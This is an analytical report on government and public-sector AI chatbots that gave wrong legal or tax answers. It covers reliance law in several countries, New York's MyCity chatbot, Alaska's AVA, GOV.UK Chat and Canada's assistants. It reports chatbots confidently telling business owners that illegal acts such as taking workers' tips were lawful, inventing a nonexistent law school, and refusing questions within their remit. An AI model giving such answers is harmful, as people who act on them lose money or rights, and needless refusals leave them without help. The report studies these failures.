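A statement by one public body may not bind another. In *Bloggs 61* (2003), the English Court of Appeal held that a police promise to an informer did not bind the Prison Service. In the United States, Richmond's first appeal failed partly because the wrong advice came from the Navy and not from the pensions office. The Government Digital Service runs GOV.UK Chat, while HMRC collects the tax, so HMRC could argue that another department's chatbot can't make promises for it. Someone who asked "the government" a tax question and got an answer under the crown logo would find that hard to accept, and a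 court might too, since the chatbot works from HMRC's own guidance.

Even a taxpayer with a good case may take it to the wrong court or tribunal. Mr Noor, a businessman, relied on wrong advice from HMRC's telephone helpline about how far back he could reclaim VAT, the UK sales tax. The ordinary tax tribunal ruled for him, but in 2013 the Upper Tribunal overturned the decision because the lower tribunal had no power to enforce a legitimate expectation in such a case. He would have needed judicial review, a court procedure for challenging public bodies. It is expensive and normally has to begin within three months, so few people would use it over a few hundred pounds of tax.

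Which? thinks a chatbot's mistake is unlikely to help a taxpayer facing a penalty, since the app keeps telling users to double-check. This may be too pessimistic, because HMRC can charge a penalty for an inaccurate return only if the taxpayer was careless or did it deliberately. Someone who asked the chatbot, opened the link and misunderstood an unclear page has a fair claim to have taken reasonable care, and a stronger one than someone who stopped reading after "No".

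Either would need proof of what the chatbot told them. The app keeps a user's conversations for 90 days, while HMRC usually has four years to correct an underpayment, or longer if the taxpayer was careless. LITRG therefore advises people to take screenshots of the answers.

### Three separate rules in Canada

Canadian courts don't allow estoppel to override a statute. In *Inland Industries*, a case about a pension plan, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the tax minister's approval did not bind him because the plan had not met the legal conditions. Legitimate expectation exists in Canada too, but it protects only procedure. For example, a court may order an agency to hold a consultation it promised, but can't order it to grant a deduction it described wrongly.

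The second rule, in the Income Tax Act, lets the minister cancel penalties or interest. The Canada Revenue Agency's published policy lists wrong information from the agency, including errors in its published material, as a reason to do so. A person misled by an official assistant could reasonably ask for this relief. It is more generous than the American rule because it covers interest, but it is discretionary and the tax remains due.

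The third, officially induced error, is a defence for someone accused of an offence. Not knowing the law is normally no excuse, but the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed an exception in *Lévis v. Tétreault* (2006) for people whom an official has misinformed about the law. The accused must have made a mistake about the law, considered the legal consequences of acting, and obtained advice from an appropriate official. The advice must have been reasonable but wrong, and the accused must have relied on it. If all this is proved, the court halts the prosecution.

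Suppose a fishing guide asks a fisheries department's assistant whether he needs a particular licence. It tells him he doesn't, and an inspector later charges him for not having one. Asking shows that he considered the law, and the department that enforces the licensing rules is the obvious one to ask. The prosecutor would argue that software is not an "official", and that a notice saying "for information only" made it unreasonable to rely on the answer. I expect the first argument to matter less than the second, because the defence exists to stop the state from punishing people for following its own advice.

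Canadians also have reason to doubt advice from human officials. Stadig, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, summarises a 2025 audit that found the Canada Revenue Agency's phone staff answered only 17% of general questions about individual tax correctly. Stadig concludes that relying on the agency in good faith does not necessarily protect a taxpayer, and recommends checking its advice against the statute. Few callers could do that. A chatbot that gave better answers than the phone line would leave them in the same legal position.

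### France's rule on published guidance

Since a 2018 reform, French law has allowed people to rely on an interpretation of the law in certain government documents on designated official websites, even if the interpretation is wrong. The protection lasts until the authority changes the interpretation. It does not apply where it would affect third parties or undermine rules that directly protect health, safety or the environment. A similar, much older rule stops the tax authority from demanding more tax from someone who followed its published interpretation.

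When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user's protection depends on where the mistake arose. If the chatbot accurately repeats a protected document that misinterprets the law, the user can rely on the document. If the document is right and the chatbot misstates it, the user probably has no protection, because the government never published the misstatement as its interpretation. A French user would therefore have good reason to save the source page as well as the chat.

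### Why Air Canada had to pay

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a private company. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. Kiplinger's *Yes, Air Canada Must Pay A Partial Refund For Its Chatbot Error* reports that the chatbot told him he could claim the reduced fare after buying his ticket. The airline refused his claim because its policy did not allow refunds for travel that had already happened.

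Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The British Columbia tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Tech Trends Global, 2024) and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. *Canada airline to pay customer after chatbot gave false information* reports that the tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable and awarded him about US$483, plus interest and fees.

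A public body would also struggle to blame its chatbot. The tribunal's view that a customer need not check one part of a website against another would help people who use official assistants. But the tribunal handles small claims, and other courts don't have to follow it. Also, no statute prevented the airline from giving Moffatt a discount, whereas a tax office has no power to give the graduate a deduction that Congress abolished. The Supreme Court made the same distinction in *Merrill* when it assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay the farmer.

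The ruling could matter more in a claim for damages. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about its chatbot's accuracy, and Canadian public bodies are sometimes liable for careless statements too. In 1969, British Columbia's Court of Appeal held a municipality liable after its licence inspector wrongly told a car dealer that he could trade on a particular site. Such damages compensate the person without changing the zoning law or the tax. A claimant would still have to show that the authority owed them a duty of care, and a warning on the chatbot would make that harder. In a US federal case, the exclusion for misrepresentation would normally defeat the claim.

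As of December 2026, there appears to be no published ruling on whether a public body is bound by, or must pay for, a wrong answer from its own chatbot. British tax tribunals have dealt with AI, but the cases in *AI at the tax tribunal*, by the Scottish accountants' institute ICAS, concern people who gave the tribunal invented or inaccurate case citations. The lack of rulings is only weak evidence that official assistants cause little harm, because many losses are too small to justify a lawyer and others go unnoticed.

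### How much difference a disclaimer makes

A disclaimer matters most where the law would otherwise protect the user. In Britain, it can defeat a legitimate expectation by qualifying an otherwise clear statement. In the United States, the government can usually demand any tax owed with or without a disclaimer, so the disclaimer mainly affects whether relying on the answer was reasonable enough to avoid a penalty.

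The IRS uses disclaimers inconsistently. Cauble found that the agency's tool for checking eligibility for the earned income tax credit, a payment for low-paid workers, displays a clear notice that the IRS accepts no liability for the estimate. The agency's publication on medical expenses has no disclaimer, although taxpayers have no greater right to rely on it. A user who compared the two might reasonably conclude that the publication was binding.

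Even people who notice a disclaimer disagree about its effect. One person in Cauble's survey thought the notice on the Interactive Tax Assistant "cleared them of any responsibility", which was too pessimistic about penalties. Another thought a misled taxpayer deserved more time to amend her return despite the notice, but was wrong about the deadline. A more useful notice would tell the graduate that she will owe the tax if the answer is wrong, and advise her to save a copy of the conversation in case she needs to contest a penalty.

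## What went wrong in New York City and in the Alaska courts?

New York City released a chatbot that told business owners that illegal practices were allowed, and left it online for almost two years after journalists reported the errors. Alaska's court system found before launch that its assistant made up answers, held it back for more than a year and then released a more modest version than planned. New York's mistakes are well documented, but there is little public evidence of how well Alaska's assistant works.

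### New York's launch

Mayor Eric Adams launched the MyCity chatbot on 16 October 2023, as a pilot on a new city website for business owners. The announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2023), promised "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages, on subjects including complying with city codes and avoiding fines. It also said the city would develop a framework for evaluating AI tools and their risks, which means the city released the chatbot before it had the framework.

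The chatbot ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already a generation old. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the city council in September 2024 that staff had done "a substantial amount of in house testing" (citymeetings.nyc, *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities*, 2024). He said the city had also let members of the public try the tool and asked what they thought of its look and feel. They mostly liked it, but their approval was poor evidence of accuracy unless they already knew the rules.

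### What the chatbot got wrong

Five months after the launch, reporters at The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, asked the chatbot questions that a shopkeeper or landlord might ask. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), which first appeared in March 2024, reports most of the errors in the table below. Rosalind Black, the citywide housing director at Legal Services NYC, a legal aid organisation, found the errors about lockouts and rent when she tried the chatbot herself. A Reuters story that 21st Century Chronicle carried a few days later reported the minimum wage error.

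| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a cut of workers' tips? | Yes | No, though employers can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| May a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
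| May a landlord lock out a tenant? | Yes | Not once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Is there any limit on residential rents? | No | Yes, for the city's many rent-stabilised homes |
| What is the minimum wage? | $15 an hour | $16 an hour since the start of 2024 |

The Markup found similar errors when it questioned the chatbot in other languages. Offenhartz (2024), writing for the Associated Press, reported further tests in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. The chatbot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment or for not disclosing a pregnancy. It also said that a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as the owner assessed the damage and told the customers.

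The voucher question shows that a single test can mislead. The chatbot once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. When ten Markup staff members then asked the same question separately, it told all ten that landlords did not. A city tester who asked only once and got the correct answer would have recorded a pass.

Some errors came from changes in the law. The chatbot's answer that the minimum wage was $15 had been right until a few months earlier. Entrepreneur asked whether businesses had to show the full price of an item, including any credit card surcharge, before checkout. The chatbot said no, although a law requiring this had taken effect that February. Updating the source pages might have fixed both answers.

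Several other answers wrongly claimed that no rule existed. The chatbot said "there are no regulations" requiring shops to accept cash, and "no restrictions on the amount of rent" a landlord could charge. If a RAG system's search finds no passage that mentions a rule about cash, the system can properly say only that it hasn't found one. The chatbot instead told owners that there was no such rule anywhere in the city. For at least one of the questions, the right answer was already on the city's own website, which, Quartz pointed out, described discrimination against tenants on rental assistance as illegal since 2008, with some exceptions. That page may not have been among the chatbot's 2,000 pages, or the search may have missed it. The city does not appear to have published a diagnosis.

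Nobody knows how many people acted on these answers. The head of a restaurant trade group told The Markup that a business owner had alerted him to mistakes. Fraser said in the hearing that the city recorded questions and the accuracy of answers but nothing that identified users (citymeetings.nyc, *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity*, 2024). That protects users' privacy, but it also meant the city could not write to the people who had asked about tips to correct the answer.

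### How a true rule led to a false answer about tips

The chatbot had a genuine source for its answer about tips. When asked "Can I take a cut of my worker's tips?", it gave an answer in three steps, followed by a link. Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) reproduces the answer in full.

1. It began with the conclusion: "Yes, you can take a cut of your worker's tips."
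2. It then cited the city's page on payroll and tip reporting. Employees who receive $20 or more a month in tips must report them to their employer, and the employer must report them in turn.
3. It finished with an inference. "Therefore", it said, "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips."

The second step is correct. The IRS's *Publication 531*, a guide for tipped employees, explains that tips are taxable income and that employees have to report them. Employers need the figures for payroll taxes. But the reporting rule doesn't determine who may keep the tips. Employers also report wages to the tax authorities, and that doesn't entitle them to take any back.

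The third step follows from the second only if an employer who must be told about tips may also keep some of them. The reporting rule doesn't give employers that right, and Section 196-d of New York's Labor Law forbids them to demand or accept any part of a worker's tips, directly or indirectly. Boing Boing noted that the page the chatbot linked to didn't address the question.

The answer had a true source, but that source supports only the second step, and the owner would act on the first and third. A Microsoft spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company was working with the city to make the answers "accurate and grounded on the city's official documentation". The chatbot had already quoted official documentation in its answer to the tips question, and that answer was still ungrounded.

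The true sentence about the $20 reporting rule probably made the answer more dangerous. An owner who opened the link would have found the rule as the chatbot described it, and might reasonably have taken that as confirmation of the rest. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues described earlier, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer even when it was wrong. A grounded reply might have mentioned the reporting rule, but it would also have said that the page did not cover whether an employer may keep tips.

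### The city's response

Weeks earlier, at a panel in March 2024, Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had promised a high standard. He mentioned the Air Canada case and said that "can't happen to government", which must not "lose that kind of trust even one time". The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* quotes a recording of the event.

After the investigation appeared, Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but refused to take it down. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said. His chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes at first and then improved. But the chatbot's mistakes can take longer to discover than a wrong turn, which a driver usually notices within minutes. A restaurant owner who has been taking workers' tips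 may learn of the error only when a worker makes a claim. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

The city did change its warnings after the investigation. The page had originally described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". It also suggested checking answers against the links, although many answers had none. The new warning called the chatbot "a beta product" and told users always to double-check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. Yet the city had advertised the tool as a guide to codes and fines, and when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes.

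The city made deeper changes that summer. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), Fraser told the council that the city had replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and made the chatbot say when a question was outside its remit. He also said that staff had checked every time anyone had asked the questions in the press reports, and that there were few errors beyond those reported. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez had just told him that people had been getting inaccurate answers about basics such as permits as recently as the previous week. About 19,000 people had asked the chatbot a question by then, according to citymeetings.nyc, so even a low error rate could have misled a fair number of them.

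### The audit and the end of the chatbot

In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services, using content from 311, its public information line. The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected auditor, was meanwhile examining the whole MyCity programme, which had cost more than $100 million. The *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) came out on 30 December. The main chatbot failures it describes are refusals and inconsistent answers, whereas The Markup had found in 2024 that the chatbot confidently told users they could do things that were illegal.

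The chatbot refused to answer questions about business licences, rubbish collection and cash assistance, replying that it knew only about New York City government topics, even though all three are city government topics. In its own review, the city found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered. When the auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its rubbish five feet from the property line, the chatbot refused to answer, then gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question word for word. It also gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but answered in detail when the auditors corrected the grammar. The auditors worried that this disadvantaged people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language.

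In its 2026 report on the closure, The Markup also noted that the city seemed to have limited the questions the chatbot would take. The limits may well have prevented some harmful answers, but in those cases the chatbot would have given people no answer instead of a wrong one.

The Office of Technology and Innovation, which ran the chatbot, told the auditors that the chatbot's answers were more than 95% accurate every week. The auditors found that the office had used the wrong count of prompts. As a share of the questions people had asked, accurate answers ranged from 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025. The office's figure also left out answers it had marked as having "room for improvement". Its reports for that month recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors had found some easily.

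The auditors and the city also drew opposite conclusions from the same feedback. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot just over 2,200 questions and left 70 ratings, 50 of them thumbs down. The auditors reported that 71% of respondents were dissatisfied, while the city preferred to count negative ratings as a share of all the chatbot's answers, which came to about 2%. Neither figure measures accuracy. Annoyed people may be more likely to leave feedback, while someone who gets a confident wrong answer about tips may be satisfied with it. The number of questions is more informative. Nearly two years after its launch, the chatbot was getting about 35 a day in a city with more than 200,000 small businesses.

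The auditors recommended structured testing to expose inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The office rejected this and the other six recommendations. It said it already did such testing. As evidence, it sent a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which the auditors found too thin to assess. Officials also said they had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing.

Zohran Mamdani became mayor two days after the audit came out. At a press conference on 28 January 2026 about the city's $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building the chatbot's foundations had cost nearly $600,000 and that the running cost was unclear. Mamdani acknowledged that closing the chatbot would hardly affect the budget gap. His spokesperson said that a member of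 his transition team had seen the press coverage and suggested closing it to save money.

The chatbot has gone offline. By 4 February 2026, its page carried a notice that the "beta test has ended" and sent visitors to the city's main website. In July, Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) described it as abandoned.

### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's court system chose a much narrower subject. The Alaska Virtual Assistant, or AVA, answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Many people go through probate without a lawyer. The court wanted a cheap version of its family law helpline, where staff listen to a caller's situation and explain the procedure and the forms. The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that advises US courts, provided a grant, and the legal technology company LawDroid built the tool. AVA uses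 RAG to draw on the court's own self-help pages.

Work on AVA, the Alaska courts' chatbot, was supposed to take three months. By the start of January 2026 it had taken well over a year and three months, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). The delay was hard to predict even late in the project. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) reported in February 2025 that AVA was in its final testing phase, but it did not launch for another eleven months.

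Much of the trouble came from answers that went beyond the court's pages. When asked "Where do I get legal help?", an early version of AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, although Alaska has no law school. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center for State Courts who worked on AVA, told NBC News that the team had this problem with every model it tried, even though AVA was supposed to use only its knowledge base. Tom Martin, LawDroid's founder, worked hard to confine AVA to the relevant court documents.

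AVA invented a law school that was in none of its sources, whereas New York's MyCity drew a false conclusion from a real rule in its answer about tips. A reader who tried to contact the law school would probably find out that it didn't exist, after wasting some time. A false conclusion about the law can go unnoticed for much longer, and restricting a model to approved pages doesn't prevent it.

Early versions of AVA offered condolences, but the people who tested it were fed up with everyone telling them they were sorry for their loss, so the team took the condolences out. The lawyers might not have spotted this problem without user tests. Members of the public were the right people to judge the tone, but the court relied on its own staff to check that the probate answers were accurate.

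### The 91 questions

The team wrote 91 questions that people might ask about probate, such as which form they need to transfer a dead relative's car into their own name. Staff put each question to AVA, recorded the answer and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then adjusted the system to keep its answers closer to the approved content, and the team tested it again.

This took too long. Jeannie Sato, the court's director of access to justice services, told NBC News that the stakes required people to review the answers, and that 91 questions were too many to run and assess. The court cut the list to a core set of 16, according to NBC News, or 15, according to the page for Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast on which Sato, Martin and Souza appeared. Some were questions AVA had previously got wrong, some were complicated, and some were basic questions that many people were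 likely to ask. The court can use a list that short to check whether an old mistake has come back, but not to measure how often AVA gets new questions wrong.

Martin expects the court will need to check AVA and change its instructions regularly, because the companies that supply the underlying models keep replacing them. Running AVA costs about 11 cents for 20 questions under one set-up, but staff time is the larger expense. Runyon advises courts to set aside at least 30% of one person's time for content and checking answers, plus 30% of another's for the technical work.

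### AVA since its launch

By the time the court released AVA in January 2026, it had given up on having the chatbot do what staff at the self-help centre do. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, said the team was "not confident that the bots can work in that fashion" because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete.

The press was harsh. Futurism's *Court System Says Hallucinating AI System Is Ready to Be Deployed* (2026) added in its headline that the court had said this only after "Dramatically Lowering Expectations". Court leaders were kinder. Souza attributed the delay to the "due diligence that was required to get it right", and the podcast's hosts, an association of court managers, called Alaska a "brave path-finder" and complained of sceptical media coverage. Lowering expectations seems to the court's credit, since a court should stop promising that its chatbot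 can do a clerk's job once it finds that it can't. Futurism's doubt about whether the tool was ready is harder to dismiss, because the court has not published AVA's results on either list of questions.

The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* sets out the chatbot's limits. AVA can explain probate procedures, identify useful forms and link to the pages behind its answers. It cannot give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case, predict what will happen, review a will or a completed form, or file anything. It covers only Alaska probate cases. Users have to accept some conditions before using it, and the court tells them to check every answer against the linked pages.

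These limits would restrict AVA to finding forms and stating general rules, but they are hard to apply. For example, the form needed to transfer a late father's car may depend on what else he owned.

The court still offers AVA on its self-help pages but does not appear to have published how many people have used it since then, what they asked or how often it was wrong.

### A 99% accuracy claim

Published accuracy figures for court assistants are hard to find. The nearest comparison is Beagle+, which answers everyday legal questions in British Columbia. It was launched in early 2024 by People's Law School, a legal education organisation, and is not an official court or government service. Runyon reports that the Beagle+ team reached "a 99% accuracy rate in legal conversations" through repeated testing and refinement.

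The claim rests on the developers' own testing. Runyon does not give the number of conversations, say who graded them or explain what counted as accurate, such as whether an answer that omitted an exception would have passed. It also matters whether the team measured the 99% on fresh questions or on ones it had used to improve the tool, since reusing questions would inflate the result. A court choosing a chatbot could not learn much from the figure without those details.

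### Launching early or holding back

Adams released a tool that told employers whom they could fire, with the view that it could be improved later. Marz usually takes the same approach to technology. She told NBC News that on other projects she jokes with her staff that they would never release a system if they expected it to be perfect, so they put out a basic version and improve it later. She made an exception for AVA because people would act on its answers, and an inaccurate or incomplete one could seriously harm a person, a family or an estate.

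A few specialists in housing and employment law could have found errors like those of March 2024 before the launch, when nobody was relying on the answers. Reporters found those errors by asking basic questions, and Black found more in her own field once someone suggested that she look. Releasing a tool early does reveal phrasing that testers don't expect, and few officials would have thought to type "for kid 5 year old". But the city could have tested unusual phrasing with a limited group of users who knew it was a trial, as the British government did with GOV.UK Chat.

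Delaying a chatbot also has drawbacks. For a year, Alaskans dealing with a death had to do without AVA, but they still had the court's self-help pages and staff, so they probably lost convenience more than access to the rules. The best argument against a long delay is that some may have turned to a general chatbot, whose answers the court had never checked. New York's business owners likewise already had the city's web pages, so the city was under no great pressure to launch when it did.

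Alaska's choice looks better, though the evidence for it is mostly about the court's process, not the answers people now receive. The court keeps transcripts of AVA's conversations, and according to its FAQ, an outside organisation may audit their quality and publish a report. Such an audit could show whether the extra year produced an assistant that people can safely use.

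## How accurate are the national assistants now in use?

The British government reports that GOV.UK Chat is 90% accurate, and the Canadian government reported 96.7% accuracy for AI Answers in its third public trial. Both figures come from the teams that built the tools, and neither government has said how many of the errors could make someone lose money or a right. Outside testers who asked GOV.UK Chat about tax easily found mistakes. An older scripted assistant at the Canada Revenue Agency did far worse in a small test, and the agency's phone staff also did badly on general questions.

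### GOV.UK Chat's two pilots

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat before releasing it. In the first, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions inside the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy was 76% at the agency's earliest benchmark and 90% in its latest figure, published in March 2026.

An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. The agency says many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. An answer that gave the right appeal deadline but left out where to send the appeal could therefore count as inaccurate.

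The agency reviewed 1,084 answers from the first pilot and the answers to 1,338 questions from the second. It used both subject-matter experts and automated graders, which are language models that score another model's answers. It has not published how many answers the experts and the automated graders each marked, or scores for individual topics.

The team credits the improvement to its data scientists and to better underlying models. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that GOV.UK Chat first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude. The team also changed how the tool searches for pages and sorts questions, so one can't tell from the two percentages which change helped most.

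GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its remit. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because they phrased their questions in ways the tool couldn't answer with confidence. The team then had it ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. If the 88% and the 90% accuracy figure describe the same set of questions, then out of every 100 questions within its remit, the tool answers about 79 accurately and 9 inaccurately, and leaves 12 unanswered.

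The agency made the tool available in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, the Government Digital Service reported, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The Service said performance matched the recent pilot but gave no new percentage. If the pilot's rates held, up to about 1,300 of the tool's answers in those seven weeks would have been inaccurate, many of them incomplete rather than false.

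The agency also reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the tool useful, a figure that appears to be based on 45 responses.

### What outside testers found

LITRG tested the released version in May 2026 on a range of common tax questions. Its most worrying result was the answer mentioned earlier, that someone who gave a house to their sister would not face capital gains tax.

Suppose a woman bought a flat for £150,000, has always let it out, and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000. Because the tax is based on the flat's market value, she has made a gain of £100,000 even though nobody has paid her. If she trusts the chatbot, she won't report the gift or set money aside for the tax. The chatbot's answer could have been right for a house that had always been the owner's only home, but it needed to state that condition.

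The tool did better when LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest had to file a tax return. It correctly gave the £10,000 threshold for savings income, pointed out that other circumstances could still require a return, and explained how the tax authority collects tax from people who don't file one. LITRG found the answer comprehensive and useful.

LITRG thought the tool was less than 90% accurate on tax overall, but it published no score and acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. In July, LITRG noted that GOV.UK Chat uses general guidance and not HMRC's manuals, the detailed instructions that the tax authority writes for its staff. That may be one reason the tool struggles with exceptions.

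Which? found more omissions than false statements. When it asked about tax on rental income, the chatbot correctly explained that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the deadline for new landlords to register. It didn't explain that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. A landlord with £12,000 of rent and £4,000 of expenses might therefore deduct both the allowance and the expenses, and declare a profit of £7,000 instead of £8,000. The answer also left out the restrictions on deducting mortgage interest and the new digital reporting rules for landlords earning more than £50,000.

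When Which? asked about those digital reporting rules directly, the chatbot explained them in detail, with thresholds and dates. So the tool had the information, but a landlord would have to know to ask for it. The permanent resident who asked Emma about eight months abroad had the same problem.

These tests can't establish an error rate, because testers look for difficult questions and their articles dwell on the failures. But tax is one of the subjects people ask GOV.UK Chat about most, and its accuracy on tax could be much lower than a single figure for all topics would suggest.

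The Government Digital Service says it can't fix errors like these question by question, because the tool covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement has to work across the whole system. Correcting the answer about the sister would mean improving the guidance itself, or how the tool finds and uses guidance in general.

### Canada's AI Answers

The Canada.ca Experience Office ran three trials of AI Answers between June 2025 and January 2026, inviting visitors from a growing number of government web pages.

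| | Trial 1, June–July 2025 | Trial 2, October–November 2025 | Trial 3, December 2025–January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with an invitation | 2 | 12 | 112 |
| Questions asked | 1,763 | 2,866 | 3,222 |
| Answers graded | 800, or about 230 | 994 | 1,155 |
| Accurate | 94% | 95% | 96.7% |
| Fully correct and useful | 66% | 80.5% | Not published |
| Positive user feedback | 88% | 77% | 65% |

The office gives two incompatible figures for how many answers experts graded in the first trial. It says they evaluated 800 answers, which would be 45% of the total, but later puts the share at 13%, or about 230 answers. Its overall figure of 30% for the three trials is consistent with the lower number, but only if it includes 174 answers that an automated grader scored in the third trial. The 94% may therefore be based on far fewer answers than it first appears. The second trial's result is better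 supported, because experts graded 35% of all the questions.

The share of fully correct answers rose the most, from 66% to 80.5%, while accuracy rose by one point. Accuracy seems to mean only that graders found no error, since the office reports that errors fell from 6% to 5% over the same two trials. An answer could count as accurate and still need improvement, often because it linked to a general topic page instead of the page the person needed.

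The share of positive user feedback fell from 88% to 65% as accuracy rose. The office attributes the third trial's lower figure to more complex topics. That is plausible, because its partner departments had put invitations on pages about unemployment insurance, public service pensions and Indian status.

In the third trial, answers to follow-up questions were "2% more likely to contain errors" than answers to first questions. This could mean a rise of two percentage points, from roughly 3% to 5%, or a negligible rise of 2% of the original rate. The office was concerned enough to look for a cause, which suggests the larger figure.

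AI Answers accepts only three questions in a session. Gil Côté, its product manager, explains in the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026) that AI tools often drift as people ask them more questions. The limit matters for legal questions because people often use a follow-up to mention the fact that changes the answer, such as being self-employed or having already missed a payment.

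The AI Answers team also writes special instructions for individual departments and gives the system example answers that experts have approved, which tools like GOV.UK Chat don't use in the same way. When the government announced its budget in November 2025, the team added instructions for it within an hour, and the system accurately answered all the public's questions about the announcement. This is a sensible way to run a service, but it may make scores higher for common or expected questions than for unusual ones.

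Little is public about a fourth trial. A session description for a digital government conference, FWD50's *Build experts into AI. Don't bolt audits on* (2026), mentions four public trials with more than 8,000 questions in total, of which experts graded at least 30%. It reports 96.7% accuracy, the same figure as for the third trial, and gives no separate result for the fourth.

Côté said the team planned a pilot in the 2026–27 financial year, which began in April 2026, before a wider release. The Government of Canada also expected to launch the service that year. As of December 2026, the government does not appear to have published results from the pilot or announced a full launch.

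### Charlie and the people on the phone

The Canada Revenue Agency launched Charlie, a scripted assistant for tax questions, in February 2020. According to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), it was still on several of the agency's web pages in December 2025.

Federal auditors tested Charlie, the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, for the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025). They asked six questions, two each about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes, and Charlie answered two correctly. Other public AI tools, which the auditors did not name, answered five of the six correctly. Charlie's replies also tended to be brief and to offer little context.

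The audit mainly examined the agency's phone lines. Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls and asked staff questions that didn't depend on a particular taxpayer's file. Staff answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 56% on benefits and 54% on business taxes. They gave complete answers less often, 33% of the time on benefits and 31% on business taxes.

Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, said Charlie's 33% was "a little more accurate" than asking an agent about personal taxes, according to the radio station CJME. This comparison makes Charlie look better than it should, because its six questions covered all three subjects, not just personal taxes. If each subject is given equal weight, the phone staff were accurate about 42% of the time, compared with Charlie's 33%. Six questions are too few to say with much confidence which was more accurate.

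The Canada Revenue Agency objected to how people were using the 17%. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* points out that the figure came from 50 calls, and that general questions make up only about a fifth of the calls the agency receives. In its own monitoring of more than 100,000 recordings a year, the agency found that staff gave accurate information 92% of the time.

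The agency is right that the 17% figure doesn't describe all its calls. In a sample of recorded calls, the auditors rated staff 93% accurate on individual tax questions about a caller's own account, such as the status of an application. They rated staff 50% accurate on general individual tax questions, though that figure probably comes from only about ten calls.

But the agency's 92% is probably too high. The auditors rechecked some of the business tax calls the agency had evaluated. The agency had rated all of these calls accurate and complete, but the auditors found that 90% were accurate and only 50% were complete. In one case, an evaluator had checked only one answer and passed the call, although the other answers were wrong. Accuracy and completeness together made up 9% of an agent's performance score, while keeping to schedule and handling calls quickly made up 45%.

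A public chatbot receives general questions, since it can't see anyone's file. The standard it has to beat may therefore be fairly low, at least at this agency. In 2024–25, only about a third of the agency's 32 million calls reached a person, after an average wait of 31 minutes. Someone who can't get through may reasonably prefer a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Still, a human adviser can notice that a caller has misunderstood the question, and a low standard on the phone doesn't reduce the harm to someone who follows a wrong answer online.

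The agency has since introduced a generative chatbot. iPhone in Canada reports that it was about 90% accurate in tests before release, compared with an earlier threshold of 70% for Charlie, but that its accuracy in real use was unconfirmed. In its reply to the audit, the agency presented the new chatbot as part of the solution for general tax questions and promised to expand the topics it covers. At a parliamentary hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, the MP Anthony Housefather asked whether the agency should improve Charlie or scrap it, because he could find no recommendation on this.

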